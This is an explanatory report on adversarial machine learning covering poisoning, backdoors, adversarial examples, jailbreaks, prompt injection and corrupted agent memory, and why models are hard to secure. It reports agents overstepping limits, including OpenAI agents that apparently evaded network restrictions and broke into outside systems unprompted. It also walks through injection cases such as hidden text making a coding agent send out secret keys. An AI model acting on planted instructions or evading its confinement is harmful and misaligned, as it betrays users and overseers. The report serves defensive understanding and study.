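# Protecting how AI systems learn and decide against attack: what is understood and what is not

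## What does it mean to attack how an AI system learns or decides?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make an AI system learn or decide wrongly, and of the defences against them. An attacker can do this without breaking into the computer that runs the system, for example by posting text on a website from which a developer later collects training data, or by putting stickers on a road sign that a car's camera will photograph. When such an attack works, the software produces a wrong result even though it runs just as its programmers wrote it.

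Much of the field's standard vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest final edition of NIST's taxonomy, describes attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML [machine learning] systems". It reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject in a single online archive between 2021 and July 2024.

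### From data to decision

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. The weights usually start out random, and training sets them. Take a model that recognises road signs. The developer collects photographs and attaches the correct label to each. Training software runs a photograph through the function, compares the output with the label, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is badly wrong. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss (the gradient), and the software moves the weights a little that way. It does this over and over, across all the photographs. In symbols, with $x_i$ for a photograph, $y_i$ for its label and $f_\theta$ for the function with weights $\theta$, training looks for the $\theta$ that makes

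$$\sum_i \text{loss}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

as small as possible. Nobody writes down a rule for what a stop sign looks like. The rule comes out of the examples, so anyone who supplies examples has some influence over the rule.

Large language models, which power chatbots, go through several rounds of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case example answers for it to imitate. In a common last round, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers rely on these later rounds to make a model refuse harmful requests. Vassilev and colleagues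 point out that different organisations often handle different steps, with one company training the model and another fine-tuning it or building a product on it. The second company may know little about the pre-training data.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is used, a phase called inference. The road-sign model takes a new photograph and gives each type of sign a score, and the highest score wins. A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Apart from its weights, the model's only information is the context, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and any documents the software has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence,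 with no separate channel for instructions.

An agent is a language model run in a loop. A program puts a task and a list of available tools into the context. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as opening a web page or running code. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done. Some agents also have memory, meaning the program saves notes during one task and puts them back into the context during another, perhaps weeks later.

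### Where each attack enters

Poisoning acts on the training data. NIST's taxonomy gives the example of detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because a plant's normal behaviour drifts over time. If an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period, the detector learns to classify those signals as normal and later misses the real attack. Poisoning can be indiscriminate, making a model worse at everything, or targeted at a few chosen inputs. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker plants examples but doesn't control their labels, as when anyone may submit a file to a malware database and antivirus software assigns the label. In *model poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the model's weights, for instance by publishing a doctored model for others to build on.

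A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. Attackers usually insert one by poisoning the training data. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and it then assigned new images with the patch to the same class.

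An attacker who uses adversarial examples changes the model's input, not its training. For a photograph $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$, the perturbation, such that $f_\theta(x+\delta) \neq y$. Researchers usually define "small" by a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of $\delta$, commonly measured as the largest change to any one pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the straight-line distance between the two images ($\ell_2$), or the number of pixels changed ($\ell_0$). Training uses calculus to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and use the same calculus to adjust the image so that the loss rises. Adversarial examples also work on physical objects. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers on real signs, and Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass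 frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or take the wearer for someone else. NIST calls attacks of this type *evasion*.

With language models the input is text, and it matters a good deal who wrote it. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues mention a chatbot that correctly refused when a forbidden term appeared in plain English and gave the harmful information when the same term came as a picture made of typed characters. In a prompt injection the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. Suppose someone has an assistant built into an email program, and a stranger sends a message containing text that tells the assistant to forward certain emails to the stranger's address. The assistant reads the message in the course of its ordinary work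 and may follow the text as an instruction. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and uses *direct* for the version in which users themselves type instructions meant to override the developer's.)

Planted text can affect an agent for longer if it is saved to the agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis of this problem that the security company Forcepoint published in August 2026. In the attack, hidden text on a web page is stored in an agent's memory as a fact, and the agent retrieves and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. This is not poisoning in the original sense, because the weights never change. But the harm is delayed, as it is in poisoning, and the web page may no longer be in the context by the time the harm appears.

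### Early history

Spam filters were among the first targets. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of evasion to theoretical work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988, but practical work began in 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that spammers could alter messages to get past the simple linear classifiers that filters then used. The first known poisoning attack followed in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, published the same year by Marco Barreno and colleagues, sorted attacks by whether they change what a system learns or only exploit what it has already learned. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that slight changes to an image could make a deep neural network, the type of model then transforming image recognition, assign the image to almost any class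 they chose. They coined the term "adversarial examples". Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method that year and tested it on simpler models.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST's taxonomy sorts the attacker's goals by the property under attack. An attack on *availability* makes the system useless to other people, an attack on *integrity* makes it produce the output the attacker wants, and an attack on *privacy* gets information out of it. For models that generate text or images, NIST adds *misuse*, where the attacker wants to get around restrictions the system's owner has set.

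What the attacker is able to change differs from one attack to the next:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Part of the training data, sometimes its labels | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor | Part of the training data, and later an input that carries the trigger | Integrity or misuse |
| Adversarial example | The input | Integrity |
| Jailbreak | The attacker's own messages to the model | Misuse |
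| Prompt injection | A web page, document or email that the model will read | Integrity, privacy or availability |
| Corrupted memory | The same, plus an agent that saves what it reads | Integrity or privacy |

Attackers differ in how much they know about an AI system. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's design. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. A *grey-box* attacker is somewhere in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. For the same reason, they use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the system's defence.

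Keeping a model secret offers only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial examples, and try them on the real target, where they often work.

NIST released a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) keeps the same dimensions of stage, goal, capability and knowledge, but writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition had "AI". The larger change concerns agents. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for them. The 2025 edition gave agents a short section and described security research on them as in its early stages.

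### One spam filter, two attackers

A small worked example shows why a threat model has to come before any claim of security. Suppose a filter gives each word a weight:

$$w = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of spam containing the word}}{\text{share of legitimate mail containing the word}}\right)$$

One simple spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero. It is trained on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. A word's weight is the natural log of the number of spam messages containing it divided by the number of legitimate ones containing it. "Lottery" appears in 200 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, so its weight is ln 20, or about 3.0. "Meeting" appears in 10 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, for a weight of about −2.3, and "schedule" appears in 20 and 100, for about −1.6. Other words have no weight in this example.

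The first attacker is a spammer who wants one advertisement delivered. The spammer chooses the words of the message and has a fair idea of which words look innocent, but cannot change the training data. An advertisement containing "lottery" scores 3.0, and the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" and "schedule" lowers the score to −0.9, and the advertisement reaches the inbox.

The company can respond by retraining the filter every night on whatever users report as spam, which raises the weights of abused words. But a second attacker, who has nothing to sell and wants the company to give up on its filter, can exploit the retraining by sending mail that will end up in the training data. Blaine Nelson and colleagues designed an attack like this in 2008, using spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. In the toy filter, 200 such messages containing both "meeting" and "schedule"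 bring the number of spam messages with "meeting" to 210 out of 1,200 and raise the weights of both words to about +0.6. A colleague's note that mentions a meeting and a schedule now scores +1.2 instead of −3.9 and goes to the junk folder. The attack involves no mislabelling, because the attacker's messages really are spam.

The filter that never retrains is immune to the second attacker but has no defense against the first. Retraining nightly gives some protection against the first attacker but exposes the filter to the second. Which of the two filters is secure therefore depends on who is attacking.

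The same caution applies to the small perturbations that much of the research literature assumes. Real attackers often ignore that limit, and a guarantee against any change of less than $\varepsilon$ per pixel does not cover larger changes, such as wearing a wig. In a study that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any optimisation. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition steps in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who got through by wearing wigs.

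### Theft and accident

Attacks on learning and deciding are different from theft, although the two often appear in the same taxonomies. A thief might try to copy a model by querying it many times, recover pieces of its training data, or find out whether that data included a particular person's medical record. NIST groups all of this under privacy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) separates attacks by the direction of influence: from data to model in poisoning and jailbreaks, from model to data when someone extracts training examples, and from model to model when someone copies a model. Theft and attacks on learning or deciding have different goals, but in practice one can make the other easier. Stealing a copy of the weights gives a black-box attacker white-box access, and Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning made it easier to tell whose data a model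 had trained on. A prompt injection can also be used for theft, as in the email case, but it still works by influencing the model's decision about what to do with a piece of text.

An attack also differs from an accidental failure, in which a model makes a mistake with no attacker involved. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures outside their taxonomy. The distinction is harder to draw for agents, because an agent may do something harmful that its operator never asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that get around its operator's limits, where "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. An agent that deletes a company's files because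 a web page told it to is the victim of a prompt injection, whereas one that deletes them without any such prompting has failed on its own. The deleted files look the same in both cases, so an investigator has to check what the agent read, including anything it saved to memory weeks earlier.

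## Why is ordinary computer security not enough?

Ordinary computer security developed around programs that people write line by line. Engineers can state at least some things such a program must never do, find the faulty line when it does one of them, and keep the program's instructions separate from what strangers type in. None of these methods carries over easily to a trained model. The servers, networks and accounts around the model still need the usual protection, but that protection does little against poisoning or adversarial examples.

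### Nothing to check the model against

The word "vulnerability" assumes a rule that can be broken. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) follows a standard definition of vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". For hand-written code, the policy can be narrow and still useful, such as "this function never writes past the end of its buffer". An engineer can test that, and sometimes prove it, without knowing what the rest of the program is for.

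For a road-sign model, the corresponding rule would be "answer 'stop sign' exactly when the photograph shows a stop sign", but nobody can define "shows a stop sign" in a form that a computer can check. If someone could, there would be no need to train the model. Writing such a rule for a language model is even harder, because people disagree about the right answer to many requests.

The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) reports a workshop at which Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, said that developers want a model to do its task perfectly, but that defining this formally is not easy. Accuracy tests measure a model's average performance, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Cryptography made little progress until researchers formally specified what attackers and defenders could do. Papernot was hopeful because he thought machine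 learning was mathematical enough to progress in the same way.

Researchers do have a partial specification. For a given input $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, they can require that

$$f_\theta(x+\delta) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

This requires only that the model give the same answer on nearby inputs, a condition precise enough to prove things about. But it does not cover larger changes, such as a wig. Zico Kolter, who develops such proofs, agreed at the same workshop that his held only under a specific threat model.

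Conventional programs reject invalid input before processing it, but this is harder to do with machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, and reports that for many of them nobody had a clear idea of what "invalid" meant. For example, a self-driving car should ignore a picture of a stop sign projected onto a wall. But the large image datasets of the time did not label projected signs differently from real ones, so training on them did not teach a detector to tell the two apart. Developers could train a second model to screen inputs, but attackers may be able to fool that one too.

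Fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes, has a similar problem. Watching for crashes works because a crash is a fault in any program, but it doesn't reveal wrong labels, which look just like right ones. In a response to the government, the Computing Community Consortium, a US research body, listed fuzz testing and input checking among the methods to re-examine for agents (summarised in Mackoul, 2026, *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*).

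### Repairing a model

In the toy spam filter, a programmer could find the weight for "meeting" and change it by hand. A large model has billions of weights, and its response to any one input depends on a great many of them, so the direct remedy is to retrain it. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can be expensive or infeasible, and that it may make the model worse on ordinary inputs. Engineers can't confine the change to the inputs that failed, so they have to test the whole model again, and they still have no specification to test it against. Evtimov and colleagues found that retraining on new examples can often stop the current attack, but they compare the process to whack-a-mole because attackers then look for a different one.

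They also found that other software often depends on the statistical pattern of a model's outputs, so a company may have to run the old model beside the new one until it has collected enough fresh data. Known weaknesses therefore stayed exploitable for long periods. They advised leaving the model alone and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can update quickly.

A quick update to a model's safeguards can also get in the way of harmless requests. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak that made the model help with cyberattacks. According to The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic re-released it on 30 June with tighter guardrails and warned that these would probably flag "benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging tasks".

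Experts disagree about how hard such repairs are. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. These views can largely be reconciled. A developer can usually block a jailbreak it knows about, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that people keep finding *universal* jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, even in the most advanced models.

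Ordinary computing also has some flaws that engineers cannot simply patch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure system by which networks tell each other where to send traffic. Nobody can fully patch Spectre or easily replace the protocol, so engineers block particular exploits and add layers of protection to make attacks harder. These examples suggest that an unpatchable flaw does not put AI outside computer security altogether. But such flaws are more common in AI than in software. Sinha and colleagues accept that small code changes fix many software flaws, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix.

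### Do the usual reporting procedures fit?

The software industry has procedures for handling security flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, and a companion scoring system rates its severity. In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it once the vendor has had time to fix it.

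In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford cyber policy programme held a workshop on whether these procedures suit AI. Musser and colleagues report that the participants thought the procedures were broad enough for many AI flaws and saw no case for a separate set. But they expected companies to respond differently to AI flaws, more often keeping a system online and trying to limit the harm when they can't remove the flaw.

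Ordinary security practice has held up well for flaws in the software around a model. A record in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, covers a flaw in how GitLab, a code-hosting product, handled text passed to a language model. The record assigns the flaw a type from the standard catalogue of weaknesses and lists the affected versions, as it would for any other bug. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) mention a draft guide on which AI flaws should get identifiers, and the working group behind the guide said that most issues arise in applications, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA describes a model that leaks its training data under attack as "behaving as expected" and places the remedy in the surrounding system. That position is hard to refute because there is no specification of what the model should have done.

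The usual procedures for reporting flaws and rating their severity work less well when the flaw is in the model. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, jailbreaking 27% and hallucination (a model's false statements) 17%. There is also no settled measure of severity. Anthropic noted this for jailbreaks when it published a draft scale after the Fable 5 episode.

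Even people who want to report a flaw in an AI system have trouble doing so. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that a useful report has to identify the model, its version and how the person reached it (for example, through a website or inside another company's product), yet most forms collected only the model's name. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but companies don't by default pass on the reports they receive. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a tool that sends one report to several developers and to existing coordinators such as CERT, which has coordinated software fixes between vendors since 1988.

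So the workshop's advice to extend existing security processes still looks sound for getting reports to the right people. But a shared inbox doesn't provide criteria for deciding whether an output counts as a flaw, or when a developer may call a flaw fixed.

### Instructions and data

Many of the worst software attacks work by getting a computer to treat data as instructions. The classic case is SQL injection, named after the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a clinic's website looks up patients by name, and its programmer builds the query by joining pieces of text:

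`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = '` + *whatever the visitor typed* + `'`

A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the name early, and the database will run the rest as part of the command. It might return every patient's record.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a template, `SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out from the template alone what the command will do. The visitor's text arrives separately, and the database only compares it with the stored names. Write $t$ for the programmer's text, $v$ for the visitor's, and $t \oplus v$ for the two joined together. The unsafe and safe versions are then

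$$\text{run}(\text{parse}(t \oplus v)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{run}(\text{parse}(t),\, v).$$

In the safe version, $v$ never reaches the parser, so nothing the visitor types can change the command, and the database doesn't have to detect an attack to stop it.

Prompt injection looks like the same problem. In December 2025 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that the resemblance is dangerous. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, takes the example of a recruiter who has a language model score CVs. The recruiter's instructions are $t$ and the CV is $v$, and a candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model computes

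$$p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid t \oplus v).$$

A language model has no parsing step to keep $v$ out of. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to disregard instructions between them. David C agrees that this makes attacks harder, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model learns how to respond to them from examples, as it does with other text. Blocking known attack phrases is weaker still, because attackers can keep rewording them. David C compares the model to a *confused deputy*, a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C describes a language model as "inherently confusable".

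This argument is about how current models work, and it doesn't prove that nobody could build one with a real boundary. Even with such a boundary, users would often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can only learn to use a new tool by following its documentation. The paper compares this to a web page loading extra code while it runs. A browser can identify the address the code came from and restrict what the code does. An agent usually has no reliable way to tell where an instruction came from, and at best a probabilistic way to limit its effect.

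SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few had secured. Safer defaults made the attack rare, but only after a decade of breaches. David C expects a similar wave if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection, and there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

### Treating the model as untrusted

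Many security researchers accept most of this and still think the old principles are the right ones. Operating systems are already designed on the assumption that any program they run might be hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several US universities, proposes treating a model the same way, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position. The model may request anything, but separate software decides what happens. The principles include *least privilege*, which means giving the model only the access its task needs; *complete mediation*, which means checking every request, with no way around the check; and *information flow control*, which means tracking where data came from and restricting where it can go.

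In one real case, an attacker hid instructions in a code file, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, followed them. It read secret keys on the developer's machine and sent them out with a network command that the product allowed without human approval. A rule against sending secrets to unknown servers would have stopped this whatever the model decided. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real products and finds an information-flow failure in each. The analysis is retrospective, so it shows where rules were missing but not whether the products would still have been useful with them.

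Fixed rules have an advantage over a model that judges each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and attackers who learn from their failures will do better. Repeated attempts don't get past a correctly enforced rule. Engineers can also inspect the rule, and tightening it never permits something it used to forbid.

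But somebody has to write the rule, and this is harder for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent gets its job from a user's request, such as "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that this request should allow the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, and by then the agent may have read text that an attacker wrote. A second language model could write the new rules, but it can also make mistakes or be fooled. Some rules can't be stated formally at all. "Do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which is a smaller case of the same missing specification.

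Tracking information is also difficult, because a language model mixes everything in its context. The only safe assumption is that its output may depend on all of it. Before long every piece of data carries every warning label, and the agent can do almost nothing. (Designs that isolate an agent's model from untrusted text try to limit this mixing.)

Another worry is that a capable agent will break out of whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, used a shared software-package service to get around network restrictions. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper argues that the restrictions were incomplete, since the package service could make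 outside connections on the agents' behalf. That seems right about this incident, but it also means that the protection is only as good as the least carefully built service the agent can reach.

The approach helps least when the model's job is to make a judgment. Suppose the recruiter follows every principle above. The model can't send email, browse the web or see another candidate's file. It receives one CV and returns a score from 1 to 10, and ordinary code checks that the score is in range. If a sentence hidden in the CV turns a 4 into a 9, the code accepts it because 9 is a valid score. Software outside the model could catch the error only if it could work out the right score, and then the recruiter wouldn't need the model.

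Spam filters, malware detectors and road-sign classifiers are in the same position. Isolation still limits the damage, since the dishonest candidate can't steal anyone else's CV. A person can also read the applications that score well before offering an interview. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Anyone who uses one anyway relies on the model itself to resist the attack.

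## Why can AI models be fooled, and must they be?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard image classifier that labels about 95% of ordinary test pictures correctly. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, which people can hardly see, its accuracy falls to 0%. Researchers have known about such attacks for more than a decade and still don't agree on why they work. The rival explanations imply different fixes, and several theorems suggest that under some conditions no fix exists.

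### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues, who found adversarial examples in deep networks, pictured them as rare pockets scattered among ordinary inputs, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. If so, an attacker would have to search carefully, and different models should have different pockets. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause that involves only multiplication and addition.

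A linear model, like the toy spam filter, adds up weighted inputs to get a score, $w \cdot x$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, the score becomes $w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$. Suppose the attacker may move each input by at most $\varepsilon$. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score shifts by

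$$\varepsilon \, m \, n .$$

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels, so $n$ is 10,000. Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the average weight size is 0.01 and the attacker moves each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, the score shifts by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. If the model converts a score $s$ into a confidence with the usual formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$, a score of 1 means 73% confidence. The attack lowers that score to −1, which means 27% confidence, and the model changes its answer.

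Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because most of them cancel out. If the weights are all about the same size, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.02, which lowers the confidence from 73.1% to about 72.7%. So a model can work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker, and the gap between the effects of random noise and an attack widens as the number of inputs grows.

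This account predicts that very simple models should be vulnerable too, and they are. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network should also fail if the attacker treats it as linear and computes the best direction only once. One deep network attacked this way misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits. The wrong answers also filled long continuous stretches in the direction of the attack, which doesn't fit the idea that they lie in scattered pockets.

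The linear account also attributes the transfer of adversarial examples between models to similar weights. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in the same direction misleads them all. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that a type of network that responds only to inputs close to ones it has learned was less likely to be confidently wrong. The attack still fooled it 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, this type of network generalises poorly to new inputs. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb."

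But the most common kind of deep network divides the space of possible inputs into a huge number of regions and applies a different linear function in each. If the simple version of the account were right, a picture and its adversarial counterpart would normally lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line between them crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks work better when they recompute the direction many times than when they take one step, which wouldn't happen if the network were close to linear.

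These objections don't refute the arithmetic, since many small changes can add up in a curved function too. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces weights that make a model so sensitive to changes people ignore. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) attributes this to the angle of the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. The boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data in directions where ordinary pictures hardly vary, so ordinary test pictures would rarely reveal the problem.

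### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the training data. Suppose photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that people can't see but that predicts the label well. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use the texture as readily as it uses ears or a tail.

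To make this precise, they treat a feature as any function $f(x)$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

It is *robustly* useful if the agreement survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the attacker's limit:

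$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A fragile, or "non-robust", feature helps a model predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. On this account, an attacker who makes a model call a dog a cat has replaced the dog's faint patterns with a cat's, and the model has responded to real evidence that people don't use.

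Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such evidence. They took each training picture, say of a dog, perturbed it slightly until a standard model classified it as something else, say a cat, and relabelled it "cat". They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog "cat". To a person, the resulting dataset looks almost entirely mislabelled. They then trained a new model on it and tested that model on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

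| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The fixed-rule result is more convincing, even though its numbers are lower, because a model that had learned from the visible content would label every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero. The actual model scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real pictures.

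In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an already robust model relied on. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust model, which suggests that the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data. They also compared five network designs and found that those that learned best from the relabelled pictures were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original model, as one would expect if transfer comes from shared fragile features.

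Some adversarial examples don't rely on useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that contain none, so a model trained on them learns nothing that holds for ordinary pictures. These perturbations also don't transfer to other models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability can have other causes, so their title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claims more than their experiments show.

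Untrained networks are an even clearer exception. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for various image networks with random weights. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the change needed to fool an older and simpler type of network is roughly the length of the input vector divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that is about 1% of the vector's length, ignoring logarithmic factors. A random network has learned no features from any dataset, so fragile features can't fully explain adversarial examples.

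### Too many features for the space available

A newer explanation is based on how a network stores information. Researchers who study networks' internals often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but networks seem to represent many more features than that. They do so by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition.

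Overlap causes interference. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, and the network reads feature $j$ along its direction $v_j$, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j) .$$

In an ordinary picture most features are absent, so the sum stays small. But an attacker can slightly activate many of them at once. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Raising each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat", although the picture is no more like a cat than before.

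Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 internal units. Such networks use more superposition when each feature appears less often in the data, so experimenters can control it. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a more than threefold increase in toy networks of this kind. The effect also ran in the other direction, with superposition falling when Gorton and Lewis trained the toy networks on attacked inputs.

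Vulnerability didn't match superposition perfectly. It dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs, and the robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. The arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

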